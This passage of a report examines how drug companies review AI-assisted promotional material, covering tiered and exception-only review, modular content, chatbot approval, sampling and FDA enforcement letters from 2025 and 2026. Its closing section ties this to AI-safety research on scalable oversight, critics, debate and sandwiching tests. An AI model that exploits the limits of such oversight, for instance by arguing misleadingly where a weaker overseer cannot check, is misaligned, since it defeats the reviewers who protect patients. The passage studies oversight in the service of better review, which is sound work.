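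Lighter review can mean less reading or fewer reviewers. Masterson (2025), in *Realizing Value in MLR with Tier-Based Review*, explains how Veeva's PromoMats supports both. The software compares keywords and images to score how similar a new document is to an existing one. A company can use the score to choose a review route and decide when to leave out some reviewers. Also writing for Veeva, Bonanno (2024) recommends involving fewer roles in reviewing low-risk items in *Streamlining Biopharma Content Review with a Tiered Approach*. In a light tier, a person usually approves only the changes between two versions and relies on an earlier approval for the rest.

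Regulators allow this for very small changes. A British company may add a name or date to a promotional invitation after certification, according to PMCPA's *Do companies need to certify the final form of all invitations*. Canada's Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board (PAAB), which reviews drug advertising before release, lets a company making a minor update highlight only the change and confirm that the rest is the same. But PAAB's *Guidance on Submission Process and Format Requirements* (2022) counts text as previously approved only if its wording, visual treatment and placement are all identical, which is a much stricter test than a similarity score.

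Similarity is also a poor measure of risk, because a few words can determine what a medical text means. Suppose the approved stroke email has 300 words, and a marketer deletes the 12 that give the absolute risk. The new version keeps 96% of the wording, so a company with a 90% threshold would label it low-risk, even though the British Code warns against leaving out the absolute risk.

Even fairly accurate labels can let more errors through than a full review of every asset. In the earlier example, reviewers spend 400 hours reading 1,000 assets, 50 of them flawed, and miss 15 of the flawed ones. Suppose the company instead gives 700 assets a five-minute check and the other 300 the usual 24 minutes. Reading time falls to 178 hours. If the labels put 40 of the flawed assets in the full-review group, reviewers who catch 70% of errors will miss 12 of those 40. If the short check catches only 20%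 of the other ten, it misses eight, so 20 flawed assets escape instead of 15.

The company could instead use some of the saved time to review the riskier assets more carefully. If reviewers spend 48 minutes on each of these 300 assets and their sensitivity rises to 90%, they miss four in this group, and the total missed falls to 12. The work takes 298 hours, still about a quarter less than before. Sorting can therefore improve quality, but only if the company doesn't use all the saved hours for extra volume.

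### An audit of 56,198 web pages

Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, used AI to rank a much larger collection of 56,198 public pages. They came from 84 websites and sub-sites of Germany's public health insurers, which publish advice on illnesses, treatments and benefits. Möller is a self-employed consultant who is developing an audit service for such websites.

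The software collected the pages, removed menus and footers, and applied fixed rules to look for warning signs. A cheap language model then separated low-priority pages from those that needed a closer look. A language model examined the selected pages in depth, with extracts from German law where relevant, and recorded passages that might need review. Because a page and a model can contain the same outdated information, Möller also used selected legal and medical updates to trigger checks. Ordinary code then tested whether each quoted passage appeared on the page. Under Möller's rules, a person must confirm a problem before anyone publishes it as a finding.

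The software sent 18,215 pages, or 32%, to in-depth review and gave the other 37,983 lower priority. It produced 35,998 records of possible problems, but for 4,631 it could not find the quoted passage on the page. It queued 21,452 records for people to review. At five minutes each, one person would need nearly 1,800 hours, or about 45 working weeks, to get through them.

Möller did not compare the ranking with human judgements, so nobody knows what share of the real errors it found. The agreement figure he reports is between two language models, which gave the same label to 138 of 182 flagged cases, or 75.8%. Two models that often use the same labels will sometimes agree by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

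kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is about 0.53, given chance agreement of 48.4%, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, one model labeled the case as needing a check against an outside source and the other labeled it as having little review value. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the labels were right, since language models often share errors.

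Möller also had a model reread 300 of the lower-priority pages. It flagged a possible problem on 100 of them and classified 42 of those problems as material. He deliberately took 270 of the 300 pages from groups more likely to contain problems, so these figures don't give a miss rate. Among the 30 ordinary low-signal pages, the model flagged only one. The results also depended heavily on the model. On the same 100 pages, one model found material problems on 31 and another on seven. If a drug company sorted its emails this way, changing the model could move many of them to a different tier.

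### Approved blocks in new combinations

Companies can also save reading time by approving parts once and reusing them. IQVIA's *Customer engagement starts with a single building block* describes a move from approving each asset as a whole towards approving individual blocks in advance. For seven years, Aquent, a marketing agency, has run a team at the drug company Merck that recombines pre-approved blocks into new marketing material.

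Veeva's *How Astellas, Merck KGaA, Darmstadt, Germany MLR Teams View the Modular Content* (2022) quotes the compliance expert Rina Newton, who says that checking content against a library of approved claims can save 70% to 80% of reviews. She doesn't explain how she reached that figure. Stephanie Loesch of Merck KGaA, which is separate from the American Merck, expected much quicker approvals. At Astellas, the UK medical director, Tim Patel, still signs the final version. Without this step, a company would have approved the parts of an asset but not the whole.

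In Canada, PAAB also reviews each assembled piece separately after reviewing the library of blocks, but it charges a lower fee and doesn't ask for the references again. Each block must include everything that belongs together, such as a headline, its data and its footnotes. PAAB also reviews a sales presentation as a whole and questions software that lets a representative choose which pages to show.

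Search engines assemble some advertisements from up to 15 headlines and four descriptions, and PAAB considers every potential combination. Pairing one headline with one description gives 60 combinations. If an advertisement shows three headlines and two descriptions in any order, there are 32,760 versions. A reviewer can't read them all, but can read the 19 lines and look for any that would mislead when shown beside another.

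The British rule is more permissive. PMCPA's *When certifying dynamic content what should be considered by signatories?* holds a company responsible for every version a reader might see, including combinations the company never certified. The company can therefore be responsible for an email that none of its staff has seen.

Suppose the library for the stroke tablet contains these three blocks, and the patients in the trial had an average age of 74:

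- **Efficacy claim:** "Over two years, 5 in 1,000 patients on the tablet had a stroke, compared with 10 in 1,000 on placebo."
- **Patient image:** A man of about 45 runs with his dog. Reviewers approved the picture for a web page about exercising with an irregular heartbeat.
- **Risk statement:** "Serious bleeding affected 14 in 1,000 patients on the tablet and 8 in 1,000 on placebo."

Software puts an efficacy claim, a picture of a runner and the bleeding figures into an email that a cardiologist opens on her phone. The claim is at the top, the picture fills the rest of the screen, and the bleeding figures are further down. The email passes a text check because every word matches the library. But the cardiologist sees the claim above a picture of a fit, middle-aged man and may assume that the trial tested the tablet in people like him. She might never scroll down to the bleeding figures,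 and if she does, she will see them just below a picture of a healthy man.

These faults come from how the blocks relate to one another. Under *Promotional Review Best Practices*, a guide from the law firm Manatt, the legal reviewer should ensure that images convey the appropriate patient population. The ABPI Code forbids artwork that detracts from warnings. A reviewer who sees each block separately can't judge either point.

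The phone layout might need its own certificate. According to PMCPA's *Does material have to be certified for each platform it appears on*, the British rule requires a separate certificate if text, artwork or impression differs substantively between devices, and signatories should review how material looks on each commonly used device. A signatory who looked at this email on a phone would probably notice at once that the bleeding figures were missing.

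The company could prevent the problem by joining the efficacy claim and the bleeding figures into one block, and by tagging each image with the patients it may represent. It could also review blocks in pairs. A library of 20 efficacy claims, 15 images and 10 risk statements makes 3,000 three-part emails, which would take 1,200 hours to read at 24 minutes each. The same library makes only 650 pairs, which would take about 22 hours at two minutes each. A reviewer checking pairs would notice the runner beside a trial of much older patients, but she would miss the hidden bleeding figures, because the efficacy claim and the risk statement fit on one screen when no image separates them.

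Libraries also go out of date. Holah reports that companies' reference libraries often contain duplicates and outdated documents, which experienced people can work around better than software can. PAAB gives a block library no expiry date, so the company has to check whether a label change affects it. If nobody removes an old risk statement, software can put it into hundreds of new emails built entirely from approved text.

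### Reading only the exceptions

In exception-only review, software clears the items that pass its checks and reviewers read the rest. causaLens sells a product that automatically clears "clear-cut" claims and sends ambiguous ones to reviewers with the evidence attached. The company says the product is in use with Syneos Health, which provides services to drug companies. The process still stops for human sign-off where regulation requires it.

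pharmaphorum's *Accelerating the medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review leveraging AI* proposes a similar route for material that a company has adapted for another country. If AI finds no localisation error, the document goes straight to approval without manual review. The approver then relies on the software's report for everything it passed.

This differs from the pre-check, where people still read every asset and can find what the software missed. In exception-only review, an error gets caught only if the software flags it and the reviewer then agrees:

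share of errors caught = software's sensitivity × share of correct flags that reviewers accept

causaLens reports sensitivity above 80% and precision above 90% in its own tests on known examples. Suppose the figures were exactly 80% and 90%, and applied to whole assets. The software would clear ten of the 50 flawed assets and flag about 44 assets in total, 40 of them flawed. If reviewers accepted nine in ten correct flags, another four flawed assets would get through. The company would release 14, about the same as the 15 that escape when people read all 1,000 without software. But reading the flagged assets would take about 18 hours instead of 400.

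That saving is the best argument for exception-only review. But real material may be harder than known examples, and reviewers would also have to read sound assets that the software flagged as ambiguous. More seriously, the software tends to clear the same kind of error each time. The sentence that gives only the relative risk of stroke matches the trial paper exactly. Software that treats an exact match as clear-cut could pass that sentence in all 180 versions, and no reviewer would see any of them.

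Advocates accept that some decisions need a person. Nick Broughton, founder of Ethos, says in Veeva's *4 Considerations for a Principled MLR in the AI Era* that AI can check references but can't decide matters on which people can reasonably disagree. Net impression is often such a matter. But exception-only review works only if the software can detect these matters.

### Approving a system that writes live

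Suppose the company puts a chatbot on its website for doctors, and the cardiologist asks whether the tablet suits patients with kidney disease. The chatbot answers in seconds, so nobody at the company can read the answer first. Staff can approve only the system: the model version, its instructions, the documents it may use, the questions it must pass to a person, and its test results.

A chatbot's promotional answer can't meet the British requirement to certify a final form, because the text does not exist when the signatory signs. The ABPI Code expects a qualified person to examine even replies that need no certificate, and a chatbot that answers instantly leaves no time for that. If such a reply ends up recommending the tablet, the company has issued promotion that nobody certified.

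American companies must file promotional material, though they do not need a certificate. According to Veeva, FDA guidance asks companies either to let the agency's reviewer use interactive material as its audience would or to describe how it works. A company could submit a working chatbot, but the FDA would not see the answers that doctors later receive.

No drug company appears to have published a full account of how it approved such a chatbot. Regulatory staff are still developing assessment methods. According to its programme, DIA's *Innovation and Technology in Promotional Review* (2026), a conference session, would give them a structured way to assess whether an AI model is suitable for prescription drug marketing.

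*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' answers with ChatGPT-3.5's on 70 questions that health professionals had sent to Hannover Medical School's drug information centre in 2023. Three evaluators assessed the answers without knowing which were which, and all three found factual errors more often in the chatbot's. ChatGPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but blind ratings of answers to real questions are still a sensible way to test a chatbot.

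But seventy questions are too few to approve a system. Even if a chatbot answered all of them correctly, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 4%, or 400 wrong answers to 10,000 questions.

The approval must also cover later changes. FDA guidance for AI-enabled medical devices describes predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out planned changes and how it will test them. A drug company could write a similar plan for its chatbot, requiring the company to retest it before returning it to use whenever the approved label or the model version changes.

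A safer design lets the chatbot choose from replies that medical staff have already approved, so only the choice of reply is automatic. The chatbot could still send a reply about mild kidney disease to a doctor who asked about severe disease, and it would have to pass unusual questions to a person. But a reviewer can check whether a standard reply fits the question much faster than she can check a new answer against its sources.

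### How many items to sample

All these methods can leave some items unread. A company can estimate how many of those are flawed by reading a random sample. If a share p of items is flawed, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number a person must read for a 95% chance of meeting at least one flawed item:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The formula assumes that the reader recognises every flaw she meets. If she spots only 70% of them, 0.7p replaces p.

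| Share of items flawed | Items to read if she spots every flaw | Items to read if she spots 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |

At 24 minutes each, 427 items take about 171 hours, more than four weeks of the review team's time. At a flaw rate of 0.1%, the 4,279 items take about 43 weeks. Better drafting therefore increases the review time needed to confirm that the drafts are good.

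Sampling measures the error rate but doesn't correct errors in the assets nobody reads. Suppose the company has 10,000 assets and 1% are flawed. A reviewer who reads 427 at random will read about four of the 100 flawed assets and spot the flaws in three. The company can correct those three, but the other 97 remain flawed.

In small batches, sampling saves little time when errors are rare. If two of the 180 versions of the stroke email are flawed, a reviewer must read 140 for a 95% chance of including at least one. Errors shared by many versions are much easier to find. If the model dropped the bleeding figures from all 36 versions for one country, 14 random readings would probably include one of them, and reading one version from each of the five countries would be certain to. The company should therefore spread its sample across countries, formats and audiences.

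The company can also hold back a whole batch until someone has read the sample. If the reader finds a flaw, the company reads the rest or corrects the system that produced them. This protects against bad batches but also delays good ones. With a sample of 299 and a reader who spots every flaw, a large batch in which only 0.1% of items are flawed would fail about 26% of the time.

Sampling is acceptable when a single error does little harm and the company can correct it later, as with an outdated logo. It also suits errors with a common cause that the company can fix. It is not acceptable as the only check for a wrong dose, because one email that no reviewer read could harm a patient. A British signatory also cannot use a sample in place of examining each promotional asset that needs a certificate.

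### Who is responsible for an unread item

Advocates of selective reading say that experts waste time on easy material. causaLens argues that ambiguous, high-risk claims wait in the same queue as trivial ones. In pharmaphorum, Basu argues that MLR staff gain authority when they define the approved claims and forbidden wording in advance, because their rules then apply to every draft. The staff can then spend their reading time on the hardest cases. The risk-sorting example supports this argument, as long as reviewers keep enough of the saved time.

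The main objection is that the signatory remains responsible even if she has not read the item. The PMCPA holds a company to all of its duties even when it uses AI. If a doctor complains about the email with the runner, the company may have a certificate from a pharmacist who approved three accurate blocks but never saw them together, so she had no chance to stop the email.

The objection is strongest in Britain, where certification began as a way to ensure that someone carefully examined the final form of material before use, according to the PMCPA's archived 2016 *Guidance about certification*. It is weaker for an American company that chose its own procedure, but doctors and patients there need the same protection from misleading material.

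A company could at least record whether the signatory read the whole asset, only the changes, the separate blocks, or a software report. It could then compare error rates between these groups of assets and return a group to full review if too many errors got through. A British company would also learn which promotional assets it should not have released, because a signatory who read only the software report can't truthfully certify that she examined the final form.

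## What regulators find after release

Regulators find some of the errors that signatories approve only after the material is released. The FDA objects through untitled letters and the more serious warning letters. Both allege a violation and tell the company to respond. The letters are the best public evidence of what gets past MLR review, because they describe real material in detail. The number of letters is much weaker evidence, because it depends heavily on how hard the FDA looks.

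### Letter counts in the United States

The FDA was far more active in the late 1990s. It says it used to send hundreds of letters a year about drug promotion. It has archived the untitled letters from 1997 to 2016, and FDA's *Untitled Letters* lists those from 2017 to November 2025.

| Year | Untitled letters |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 |
| 2018 | 5 |
| 2019 | 7 |
| 2020 | 2 |
| 2021 | 4 |
| 2022 | 3 |
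| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 5 |
| 2025 | 63 |
| 2026 (to early December) | at least 23 |

Warning letters about promotion were even rarer. World Pharma Today counts one in 2023 and none in 2024. Companies filed over 150,000 promotional pieces with the FDA in 2024, so the agency sent about one untitled letter for every 30,000 pieces.

In September 2025, the FDA sent 56 untitled letters, 52 of them dated the same day. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2025), a law firm's summary, also counts more than 50 warning letters in the same quarter. The recipients included telehealth companies and compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines themselves, according to Manatt's *FDA Releases Enforcement Letters Related to DTC Advertising* (DTC means direct-to-consumer). World Pharma Today reports that the FDA was also sending thousands of more general letters telling companies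 to remove misleading advertisements, so the total for 2025 depends heavily on whether those are included.

The heads of the FDA's drug and biologics centres signed the September letters, which did not mention OPDP. *Decoding FDA's Recent Advertising Enforcement Actions*, from the consultancy ProPharma, calls this an "unexplained departure from prior practice". It suggests that the campaign began with the agency's leadership rather than OPDP's routine reading. A twelvefold rise in letters within a year can't reflect an equal decline in the quality of companies' review.

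The pace then slowed but stayed above its old level. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) lists four untitled letters in the last quarter of 2025. OPDP posted nine more untitled letters and one warning letter in the first quarter of 2026, then ten untitled letters in the second. Two more in July brought the year's total of untitled letters to 21.

RAPS has since reported two more untitled letters from the FDA. *FDA issues untitled letter to Alar for false advertising of investigational drug* describes one about claims for an unapproved ketamine treatment for depression. *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment* reports that Arcutis received the other over a television interview in which the gymnast Simone Biles discussed the benefits of its drug Zoryve without mentioning the risks.

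### The plan to change broadcast advertising

The FDA also plans to close what it calls a loophole in the rules for television and radio drug advertisements. A broadcast advertisement must state a drug's main risks, but it can leave out the rest of the safety information if it tells people where to find it, for example on a website. This is called "adequate provision", and the FDA described how to meet the requirement in 1997.

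The FDA's planned rule on drug advertising has progressed slowly. CHC's *Plausible Options for a FDA Rulemaking on Rx Adverting*, from an industry coalition, reported that the goal was a draft by the end of March 2026, and then that the date seemed to be slipping. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* describes the rule's inclusion in the government's 2026 agenda. In July, Coats (2026), in *FDA Prepares An 'Economically Significant' Change for Radio*, reported that the FDA had classified the plan as economically significant, but the proposal had not appeared by the end of that month. In November, Zywicki (2026), in *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*, attacked the plan as a disguised ban. The FDA would have to consider public comments before finalizing a proposal, so adequate provision is likely to survive for some time after one appears.

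Specialists quoted in RAPS's *Experts* also expect the change to work as a ban, because reading out a full safety profile would take too much expensive airtime. They add that many viewers might find such advertisements hard to understand. In July 2026, the campaign group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA for an explicit ban on advertising prescription drugs to consumers, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*. The group argued that stricter enforcement can't fix the harms.

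Neither change would affect the stroke email, which goes to doctors, but either could sharply reduce the number of letters. At least seven of the nine untitled letters in the first quarter of 2026 concerned television advertisements. If those advertisements disappeared, the number of letters would fall even if companies reviewed everything else exactly as before.

### What a reviewer could have caught

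In July 2026, OPDP objected to emails that Sanofi sent to healthcare professionals about Beyfortus, an antibody that protects young children against the respiratory virus RSV. The FDA approved Beyfortus to prevent RSV disease of the lower respiratory tract, but the emails referred simply to "RSV disease". OPDP alleges that this suggested a broader use, even though the emails also gave the full approved wording.

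A regulatory reviewer who compares each description of the drug's use with the label should notice within seconds that "RSV disease" leaves out "lower respiratory tract". Software should catch this too, with a rule that flags "RSV disease" whenever those words are missing. A reviewer may well have noticed the omission and accepted the phrase as shorthand because the full wording appeared in the same email. If so, reading more slowly would not have changed her decision.

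The same month, OPDP objected to a Viatris video about TOBI Podhaler, an inhaled antibiotic for people with cystic fibrosis. A voice-over suggested that patients could use the inhaler "in the car" or "anywhere", but the approved instructions include several detailed steps that require good light and stable conditions.

To catch this, a reviewer has to read the instructions for use and imagine following them in a moving car. A pre-check that compares claims only with clinical papers would miss it, because no trial result is wrong. OPDP had already given companies a hint in January, when it sent argenx two letters about television advertisements for Vyvgart Hytrulo, an injection that patients can give themselves. The advertisements showed patients travelling and playing golf, and one patient said the injection took about 30 seconds. The instructions require the medicine to warm up for 30 minutes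 on a clean, flat surface.

Levy and Koblitz (2026), in *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*, point out that the video's code, TOBI-2022-0131, suggests Viatris had used the video since 2022. If so, it was in use for about four years before the FDA objected. Britain requires a new certificate every two years, which would have given a signatory at least one more chance to catch the problem. The date also means that some of the 2026 letters concern material that companies approved before language models wrote much of their marketing.

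On its website, BioCorRx claimed that Lucemyra was unique among non-opioid drugs in having FDA approval and a proven effect on opioid withdrawal symptoms. The claim was misleading, OPDP alleges, because the FDA had approved other products with the same active ingredient, lofexidine. A reviewer could have checked the claim against the FDA's public records of approved drugs. Such a claim can also be true at launch and become false when a competitor wins approval, so reviewers need to check it more than once.

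The page also included the claim that lofexidine should be "the preferred choice" for outpatients, and visitors had to click a heading to see the safety information. A reviewer who saw the page as a PDF with every section expanded would have found the safety information in place, and would have had to open the live page to see that it was hidden.

ImmunityBio sells Anktiva for a type of bladder cancer, to be used with an older treatment called BCG. Its website reported that 99% of patients had not died of the disease after 36 months. OPDP alleges that the figure can't show a benefit from the drug, because every patient in the trial received Anktiva and there was no comparison group to show how many would have survived without it.

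A statistician would easily catch this error, but a reviewer who only matches numbers to sources would struggle to. ImmunityBio had also received a letter about similar claims in September 2025, four months before OPDP objected again. By then its reviewers should have known the FDA's position. Either they were slow to act, they disagreed, or someone else decided to keep the claims.

In March 2026, OPDP followed up with a warning letter about a television advertisement and a podcast. In the podcast, the company's executive chairman said that Anktiva "actually can treat all cancers". A reviewer could reject that claim using the label alone. OPDP also alleges that the two items suggested that all patients with the approved cancer would stay free of it long term. In the trial, 62% of 77 patients had a complete response, and 40% of those responses lasted at least two years, which amounts to about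 19 patients, or a quarter of the total.

### Accurate numbers, misleading claims

Two other letters from 2026 concern problems much like the one in the stroke email. Incyte's website for Niktimvo, which treats a complication of transplants, said that 75% of patients, or 59 of 79, had a response. The figure was correct, but all 59 responses were partial. The page defined partial and complete responses, but OPDP thought it still gave the impression that patients had achieved complete ones.

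A Johnson & Johnson television advertisement said that about one in two patients taking Tremfya were in remission after a year. The figure came from a study of patients who had already responded to the drug in the first 12 weeks. The study excluded the 38% to 39% or so of people who started treatment but had not responded by then, so only about 61 of every 100 who started could enter it. A viewer deciding whether to start the drug needs to know the remission rate among everyone who starts, which would be about 31 in 100 after a year, assuming that none of the others recovered later.

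Both claims would pass a check of each number against its source, but a reviewer who knew the whole trial could catch them.

### Does the FDA read too literally?

Levy and Koblitz, who write for the FDA Law Blog, think OPDP has started sending letters for the sake of sending them. They call the Beyfortus and TOBI Podhaler letters "filler" and suspect the office has an internal quota. In both cases, the company had supplied further information, which OPDP dismissed as insufficient. Levy and Koblitz doubt that anyone would prescribe or use either product based on the advertising alone. They also wonder whether sending so many letters has made each one less effective.

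Other lawyers take the two letters more seriously. The law firm AGG says in *(My FDA, Just Wrote Me) A Letter* that both illustrate the core compliance risks of broadening the approved use and oversimplifying the instructions. In an earlier article, *Gimme Shelter*, AGG concludes from a series of 2026 letters that OPDP judges the net impression, so footnotes and links won't make up for a misleading main message.

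The criticism is reasonable for Beyfortus, since a doctor would probably read the label before giving a child the antibody, and the email included the full approved use. The criticism is much weaker for Niktimvo, because a patient could read every word about the 75% response rate and still expect too much.

Companies have to plan for OPDP's reading whether or not they agree with it. In at least six of the ten letters from the second quarter of 2026, OPDP acknowledged that the detail it considered missing, or a qualification, appeared somewhere in the material. It objected to the information's placement, its small type, or how little it did to correct the main claim. A pre-check that only looks for required wording would have found at least some of that wording in each of these items.

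This complicates any measurement of reviewers' sensitivity. If a company plants a phrase like "RSV disease" in a test email and a reviewer passes it, she may have missed it or decided that it was acceptable. The company should ask her which, because more time or fewer assets would help if she missed the phrase, but only a clearer standard would help if she thought it was acceptable.

### Material that bypassed review

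Some of the worst material may never have reached a reviewer. OPDP alleges that BioCorRx did not file its Lucemyra page at the time of publication, and that ImmunityBio did not file its podcast. In 2025 it made the same allegation about a social media post in which Sprout's chief executive promoted the company's drug Addyi without mentioning any risks. OPDP had sent Sprout a warning letter in 2020 about similar promotion.

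Outsourced Pharma (2026) reports that eight of 11 firms that received warning letters had failed to file the promotional material. A missing filing is a fairly good sign that the normal process broke down, because regulatory reviewers usually know when to file. However, a company could also approve the material and forget to file it. Faster reviewers and better software would not help with material that nobody submits for review.

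Court cases sometimes explain what happened inside a company, which FDA letters rarely do. In 2002, the biotechnology company InterMune announced in a press release that its drug Actimmune had prolonged survival in a fatal lung disease. The trial had missed its main goal, and the most impressive figure came from a subgroup that the company picked out afterwards. InterMune paid nearly $37 million in 2006 to settle allegations that it had promoted the drug for this unapproved use.

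A jury later convicted its former chief executive, Scott Harkonen, of wire fraud over the press release. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2013, and President Trump pardoned him in 2021. In its ruling, the court cited evidence that Harkonen had stopped the company's clinical staff, who could have challenged the headline, from seeing the text before publication. To prevent this, a company has to make release impossible without a sign-off, even for its chief executive.

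### British cases and the 75% claim

Aithena's founders claim that nearly 75% of recent PMCPA cases involved faults that review should have caught. The claim helps sell their software, and it depends on which faults review should be expected to catch. Two well-known British cases show how hard that is to decide.

In a case that became public in 2024, the PMCPA ruled against Pfizer because senior British employees had shared an American colleague's social media post about the company's COVID-19 vaccine in 2020, before it was licensed. A reviewer would have spotted the problem at once, so the case could easily count towards the 75%. But employees can share a post without submitting it for review. Training and rules on personal accounts would have helped more than a better reviewer.

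The other case led the ABPI to suspend Novo Nordisk for two years in March 2023. The company had sponsored weight-management courses for health professionals, and the PMCPA found that the courses were disguised promotion of its drug Saxenda. The main fault was that participants could not clearly see the company's role. A signatory could have caught this only by asking who was paying for the courses and why, not by checking the numbers on the slides.

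Even if the 75% is right, it doesn't show how often reviewers fail. Suppose the PMCPA decides 100 cases and 75 involve faults that reviewers should have caught. If companies certified 10,000 items in that period, those 75 cases are 0.75% of the total. If they certified 100,000, the share is 0.075%. Both are minimums, because the PMCPA mostly learns of problems through complaints, and a cardiologist who doesn't notice a misleading claim won't complain about it.

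Hindsight also makes faults look easier to catch. Once a panel has explained why a sentence misleads, almost any reader can see the fault. In a fairer test, experienced signatories would review the disputed items mixed with similar ones that drew no complaint, without knowing which were which. If they flagged 75% of the disputed items and few of the others, Aithena would have good evidence for its claim.

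### Telehealth sellers and AI-generated advertising

None of the allegations in the letters described above depends on who or what wrote the material. A false claim breaks the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote it, so the FDA doesn't need to find out where it came from. This makes it hard to tell from the letters whether AI has made drug promotion worse.

Telehealth companies that sell compounded weight-loss drugs are an obvious place to look for badly controlled AI advertising, but the accounts of FDA letters cited here concern what the companies sold and claimed, and do not mention AI. These drugs are supposed to contain the active ingredients of approved GLP-1 medicines, such as the semaglutide in Wegovy. RAPS's *FDA cites companies for CGMP violations* reports that the FDA cited more than two dozen telehealth companies for marketing them without authorisation. Covington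 counts over thirty warning letters to compounders in the first quarter of 2026.

These sellers work largely outside the system that produces MLR review. The FDA does not approve compounded drugs, so there is no approved label for a reviewer to compare an advertisement with. Companies that hold an approval must file their promotional material, but these sellers hold no approval for the compounded versions. Some may ask a lawyer or doctor to check their advertisements, but the published allegations don't show whether they do.

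AI-generated content might overwhelm the reviewers at an established drug company, but a small telehealth seller may have no reviewers at all. Such a seller can use the same AI tools to produce hundreds of advertisements, including pictures of patients who don't exist. Much of the harm from AI-generated medical advertising could therefore come from companies without human sign-off.

### The FDA's own use of AI

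When the FDA launched its campaign in September 2025, it said it was already using AI and other technology to find and review drug advertisements. It does not appear to have published how many violations these tools find or how many of their flags are correct.

Even with a good tool, FDA staff would have to review what it flagged. Suppose the agency scans 150,000 pieces a year and 1.5% of them, or 2,250, are misleading. If the software finds 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it produces about 2,140 correct flags and 7,390 false ones. Reading all the flagged pieces at 24 minutes each would take about 3,800 hours, nearly two years of work for one person. The FDA could manage that, but its staff would still have to decide which of the correct flags justified a letter.

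If the FDA's software misses some of the same errors as the software that companies use for pre-checks, the agency won't object to those errors, and a company may take the lack of objections as proof that its pre-check works. The FDA could reduce this risk by having staff read some pieces that its software did not flag.

### What letter counts can prove

The number of letters in a year is the product of several quantities:

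letters = pieces released × share misleading × share the FDA examines × share of those it recognises × share it pursues

The number of letters is public, and filings give a rough figure for the number of pieces. The other four quantities are unknown, so the same number of letters is consistent with many different error rates. If 1.5% of the 150,000 pieces filed in 2024 were misleading, the FDA's five untitled letters amount to one for every 450 misleading pieces. If only 0.15% were misleading, they amount to one for every 45.

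Letter counts are an especially poor way to detect the effect of AI. Suppose companies triple their output, the share of misleading pieces stays the same, and FDA staff examine as many pieces as before. The number of misleading pieces triples, but the share that the FDA examines falls to a third of its previous level, so the number of letters does not change. A drug company could cite the flat count as evidence that its reviewers had kept up.

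The number of letters can also rise while promotion improves. If companies cut the share of misleading pieces by a third and the FDA examines twice as many pieces, it will send about 33% more letters.

The FDA's attention also moves between types of material. Television dominated the letters in the first quarter of 2026, but at least seven of the ten in the second quarter concerned websites, emails, a brochure or online videos. It is unlikely that companies' television advertisements improved and their websites got worse within three months. The FDA also returned to products it had already criticised, sending letters about Anktiva, Neffy, Amvuttra and Photofrin in September 2025 and again in the first half of 2026. Their companies may have learned little from the first letter, or the FDA may have watched them more closely.

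Individual letters are more useful than the total. Each describes a claim that a company released and the FDA considers misleading, and a review team can use that claim to write a new rule or plant a realistic test error. Companies have 15 days to respond, according to *FDA continues its crackdown on drug advertising with three untitled letters* (Eglovitch, 2026). A letter is still an allegation, and the company may have a good answer.

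The FDA could estimate the error rate of released material by reading a random sample of what companies file. If its staff read 1,000 pieces and found 15 misleading, the true rate would probably be between 0.8% and 2.5%. At 24 minutes per piece, the reading would take 400 hours. Repeating this every year with the same standard would show whether the rate was rising as companies used more AI, which counting letters cannot show. The sample would miss material that companies never file, such as the Anktiva podcast.

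## What the case shows about human oversight of AI

AI safety researchers study a wider version of the sign-off problem that drug companies have. They call it scalable oversight, which means supervising AI output that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. Most of their work concerns difficulty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) defines the question as how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. MLR teams mainly have too much to read. A pharmacist with an hour can understand every claim in the stroke email, but with ten minutes she can't open all twelve references. She has to trust the writer on the ones she doesn't open, much as a reader with no medical training would.

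### Critics, debates and tests with non-experts

One proposal is to give the human judge an AI critic, a second model that looks for flaws in the first one's output. A pre-check is a simple critic. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Of the criticisms that only the AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct, so critics can find problems that people overlook. But two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. A company would therefore probably gain more by adding one AI critic to its human reviewers than by replacing them with three.

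In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. MLR reviewers are in much the same position, because the stroke email presents only the case for the tablet. In a debate, a second model would have to make the best case that the email misleads, and the extra serious bleeding would be an obvious point to raise.

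Researchers also need a way to tell whether such help works. In a method called sandwiching, non-experts supervise a model with whatever assistance the researchers want to test, and experts then check the result. In an early test by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people who could question an unreliable chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and people without it. A drug company could run a similar test cheaply, because it employs both groups. Junior reviewers would check 100 emails with the help of a critic, and senior signatories with plenty of time would then identify the errors in them. The company could then calculate the sensitivity of people and software working together, a figure missing from the published account of Aithena's tests.

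### A debate experiment with 507 people

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate helps people who start with a wrong belief. The study used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read or took part in an exchange, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of up to 100 words.

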